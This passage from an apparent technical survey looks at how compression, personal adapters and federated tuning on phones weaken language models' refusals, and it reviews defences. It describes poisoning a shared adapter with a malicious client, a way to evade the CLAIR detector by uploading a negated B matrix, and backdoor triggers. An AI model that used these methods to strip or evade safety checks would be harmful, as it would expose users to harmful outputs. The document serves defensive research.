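Phones usually need compressed models, and compression can change how often a model refuses requests, even without fine-tuning. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the largest drops in refusals, from tests of 51 combinations of model and compression format. AWQ and GPTQ, two methods that use sample data to choose the rounded weights, lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-1B by 62 and 68 percentage points respectively, and that of the 3B version by 23 and 21 points. Q4_K_M, a common format for running models locally, changed the refusal rate by less than three points in all six models.

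Text-quality scores did not reveal the loss, and for the 1B model they rose by eight points. Rounding has no obvious way to improve a model, so the rise probably reflected something else, such as the length or format of the answers. The size of the loss is also uncertain. When a language model judged the replies, the largest change in refusals was 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, sent 100 harmful prompts to models before and after four-bit compression. (They are not the Li and colleagues who measured fine-tuned image models.) The paper reports how many outcomes changed and how many refusals each model lost. The last two columns are calculated from those figures by subtraction.

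| Model | Outcomes changed | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Net change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21 | 5 | 16 | +11 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 22 | 10 | 12 | +2 |

Two of these three models refused more often after compression, which conflicts with Li and colleagues' conclusion that compression systematically weakens safety. The refusal counts are also rough, because their software treated any reply containing a word such as "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal, so a harmful answer with a warning attached would count as safe.

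Many of the changed outcomes may also be noise. Kaya found that eight-bit compression, which hardly affects a model's predictions, changed the judged outcome for 3–10% of prompts without significantly changing the overall rate. A small difference in the weights can alter an early token, and the rest of the reply then diverges.

Kaya tested whether four-bit compression does more than this by comparing it with other changes of the same size. If W is a weight matrix and E its rounding error, the compressed model uses W + E. Kaya also built a mirror version, W − E, and six versions with shuffled or random errors as large as E. The table gives the change in each version's compliance rate, in percentage points. Qwen was given a reply to continue whose first eight tokens already complied with a harmful request, while Llama received ordinary jailbreak prompts.

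| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard four-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The two standard versions shifted in opposite directions, and random errors of the same size had almost no effect on average. Each shift therefore depends on the particular rounding error as well as its size. Llama complied less, but its refusal rate on harmless requests written like jailbreaks also rose by 5.7 points, so it was no better at recognising harm.

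Halving Llama's rounding error still made it 5.8 points less compliant, while its predictions on ordinary text hardly changed. A developer who checks only text quality would miss such a shift.

Kaya's AWQ version of Llama-3.2-3B showed no significant change, whereas the refusal rate of Kadadekar's fell by 23 points. They used different prompts and different compressed files, so the results don't strictly conflict, but they show that a file's format is a poor guide to its safety. Kaya's estimates are also uncertain. Using human labels raised the estimate of Qwen's shift from 6.2 points to 19.4 (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4), and Kaya was the only person labelling.

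Compression mostly affected larger models less. In *MOMAT* (2026), it raised attack success by 3.0 to 4.4 points on the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 and slightly lowered it on the 13-billion version. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), the compression method AWQ changed the share of safe answers from 92.9% to 93.7% for Gemma-7B and from 83.3% to 80.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. Another method, SmoothQuant, reduced Gemma's share of safe answers to zero, but almost all its replies were invalid rather than harmful.

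Kaya, Kadadekar, and Li and colleagues tested compressed models without personal adapters. If a device merges an adapter into the model's weights and rounds the weights again, each user's copy will have different rounding errors. Kaya's results suggest that refusals could then shift differently for each user, and a developer's test of the shared model would not detect these shifts.

### Harmful clients in federated tuning

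In federated tuning, a malicious client can train its adapter on harmful questions and answers, and the server never sees the text. The result with 5% harmful data shows why this is a concern. A single client can reach that share if it is one of 20 with equal amounts of data and trains only on harmful examples.

However, averaging adapters isn't the same as training on pooled data. The malicious adapter has only one-twentieth of the weight in each round, so the 94–96% figure is a reason for concern but not an estimate of what would happen. Still, the honest clients may not undo the damage, because ordinary personal messages contain few harmful requests to refuse.

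He and colleagues note that even a small share of contaminated clients can distort the shared adapter and leave honest clients worse off. Their method, CLAIR, looks for clients whose A matrices don't fit with the others. It splits the differences D_g between the adapted weights of each pair of clients g into a low-rank part L and a sparse part S by minimising

½ Σ ω_g ‖D_g − L_g − S_g‖² + λ_L ‖L‖_* + λ_S Σ ‖S_g‖

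The first term keeps L + S close to the observed differences, and ω_g sets the weight of each pair. The norm ‖L‖_* is the sum of L's singular values, and penalising it keeps the rank of L low. The last term keeps most blocks of S at zero, and the nonzero blocks indicate the contaminated clients.

In the text-copying experiment, CLAIR identified the contaminated client, and honest clients ended up more accurate than with local tuning or plain averaging. However, the experiment did not test refusals, and CLAIR still allows harmful changes to B. For example, uploading −B would reverse the learned correction without changing the input combinations that CLAIR compares.

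The calculation could also require a lot of memory. 100 clients form 4,950 pairs, so the differences for a single matrix of 3,072 by 3,072 weights would take about 187 GB at 32 bits per value. A server could store the adapters in low-rank form instead, but it would need a version of the algorithm that works directly on that form.

A simpler check is to test the combined adapter on fixed sets of harmful and harmless requests before sending it out. This requires no user data and would reveal a broad failure to refuse harmful requests. It would probably miss a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. The server also could not test the changes each client later makes on its own device.

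### Defences light enough for a device

The simplest precaution is to mix refusals into the personal training data. Adding 20 refusals to 200 personal examples of similar length makes training take about 10% longer. *Unforgotten Safety* treats the loss of refusals as forgetting and adapts methods from continual learning, where rehearsing old examples is a standard technique. The mixture should also include harmless requests that sound alarming, or the model may learn to refuse too much.

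*DataShield* (2026) instead looks for harmless training examples that push a safety-critical layer towards compliance, and removes them. If this takes one forward pass per example, it adds only a few per cent to the computation for ten training passes. For a single user, the filter could also remove typical requests, which the adapter is supposed to learn from.

Another approach restricts what the adapter can change. SaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, protects a set of directions in the layer's output that matter for refusals. If the columns of U are those directions, at right angles to one another and of length one, the general idea is

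W = W₀ + (I − UUᵀ)BA

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose the layer has two outputs, the protected direction is (1, 0), and the adapter would add (−0.4, 0.3). The projection removes the first number, so the layer adds (0, 0.3). After training, the device can multiply the projection into B, so the finished model needs no extra computation.

In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Llama's refusal rate after tuning on harmless data was 99% with SaLoRA and 95% with ordinary LoRA. When 5% of the tuning data was harmful, attacks on models tuned with SaLoRA still succeeded 84% of the time on Llama and 88% on Qwen. SaLoRA may therefore help against accidental damage, but it does little to protect against harmful data.

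The compression studies suggest one reason for this. Earlier work traced refusals to a single direction in a model's activations, but keeping that direction intact doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse. Kadadekar found the direction almost unchanged in every AWQ and GPTQ model tested, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Kaya found only a weak link between movement along the direction and compliance.

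A device can also merge the adapter at reduced strength, using W = W₀ + s · BA with s between 0 and 1. This needs no further training, but a few values of s must be tested. Kaya's experiment with half the rounding error is a reason for caution, because more than half of Llama's shift remained, though a trained adapter may behave differently. A smaller s also removes some of the personalisation.

Some defences do the work before the model reaches the phone. Latent adversarial training brings back a radius by changing the model's internal activations h instead of its text:

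min over θ of the average, over the data, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, h + δ, y) ]

Here y is the desired reply, such as a refusal. The developer does the computation for the extra attack steps once, and they add no computation when the model runs.

It gave little protection against later tuning in TamperBench, where a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained this way was about as easy to turn harmful as the original. That doesn't rule out a benefit against hostile prompts, which are a different threat. Two other defences did slightly better. CRL, which trains the model to keep harmful and harmless content apart internally, lowered the average score after harmless tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. TAR, which simulates harmful tuning during training, lowered the worst score by 0.12 but also cut accuracy on the knowledge test from about 45% to 18%.

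Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, which may be closer to what could happen by accident on a phone. After they tuned the defences' settings, a TAR variant reduced the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Booster, another defence applied before release, reduced it from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but neither defence withstood the full attack.

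Pruning may also help. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B had a harmfulness score of 0.30 after harmless LoRA tuning, but only 0.04 if the researchers had pruned it first. The reduction was 88% for this model and 32% for the largest one tested, with 32 billion weights. If the reduction keeps growing as models shrink below eight billion weights, that would be encouraging for phones.

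*Q-resafe* (2025) proposes a safety patch for models that have already lost refusals through compression. A developer would still have to test the patch with each kind of adapter.

A personal adapter can't weaken a filter that sits outside the model, like Apple's guardrail. But the filter takes extra memory and time, and one that looks for violent or sexual content won't recognise an instruction to forward a message. For actions like that, the phone's software can ask the owner before anything leaves the device. This works even when the model has been fooled, as long as the assistant can't approve its own request and the owner reads the question.
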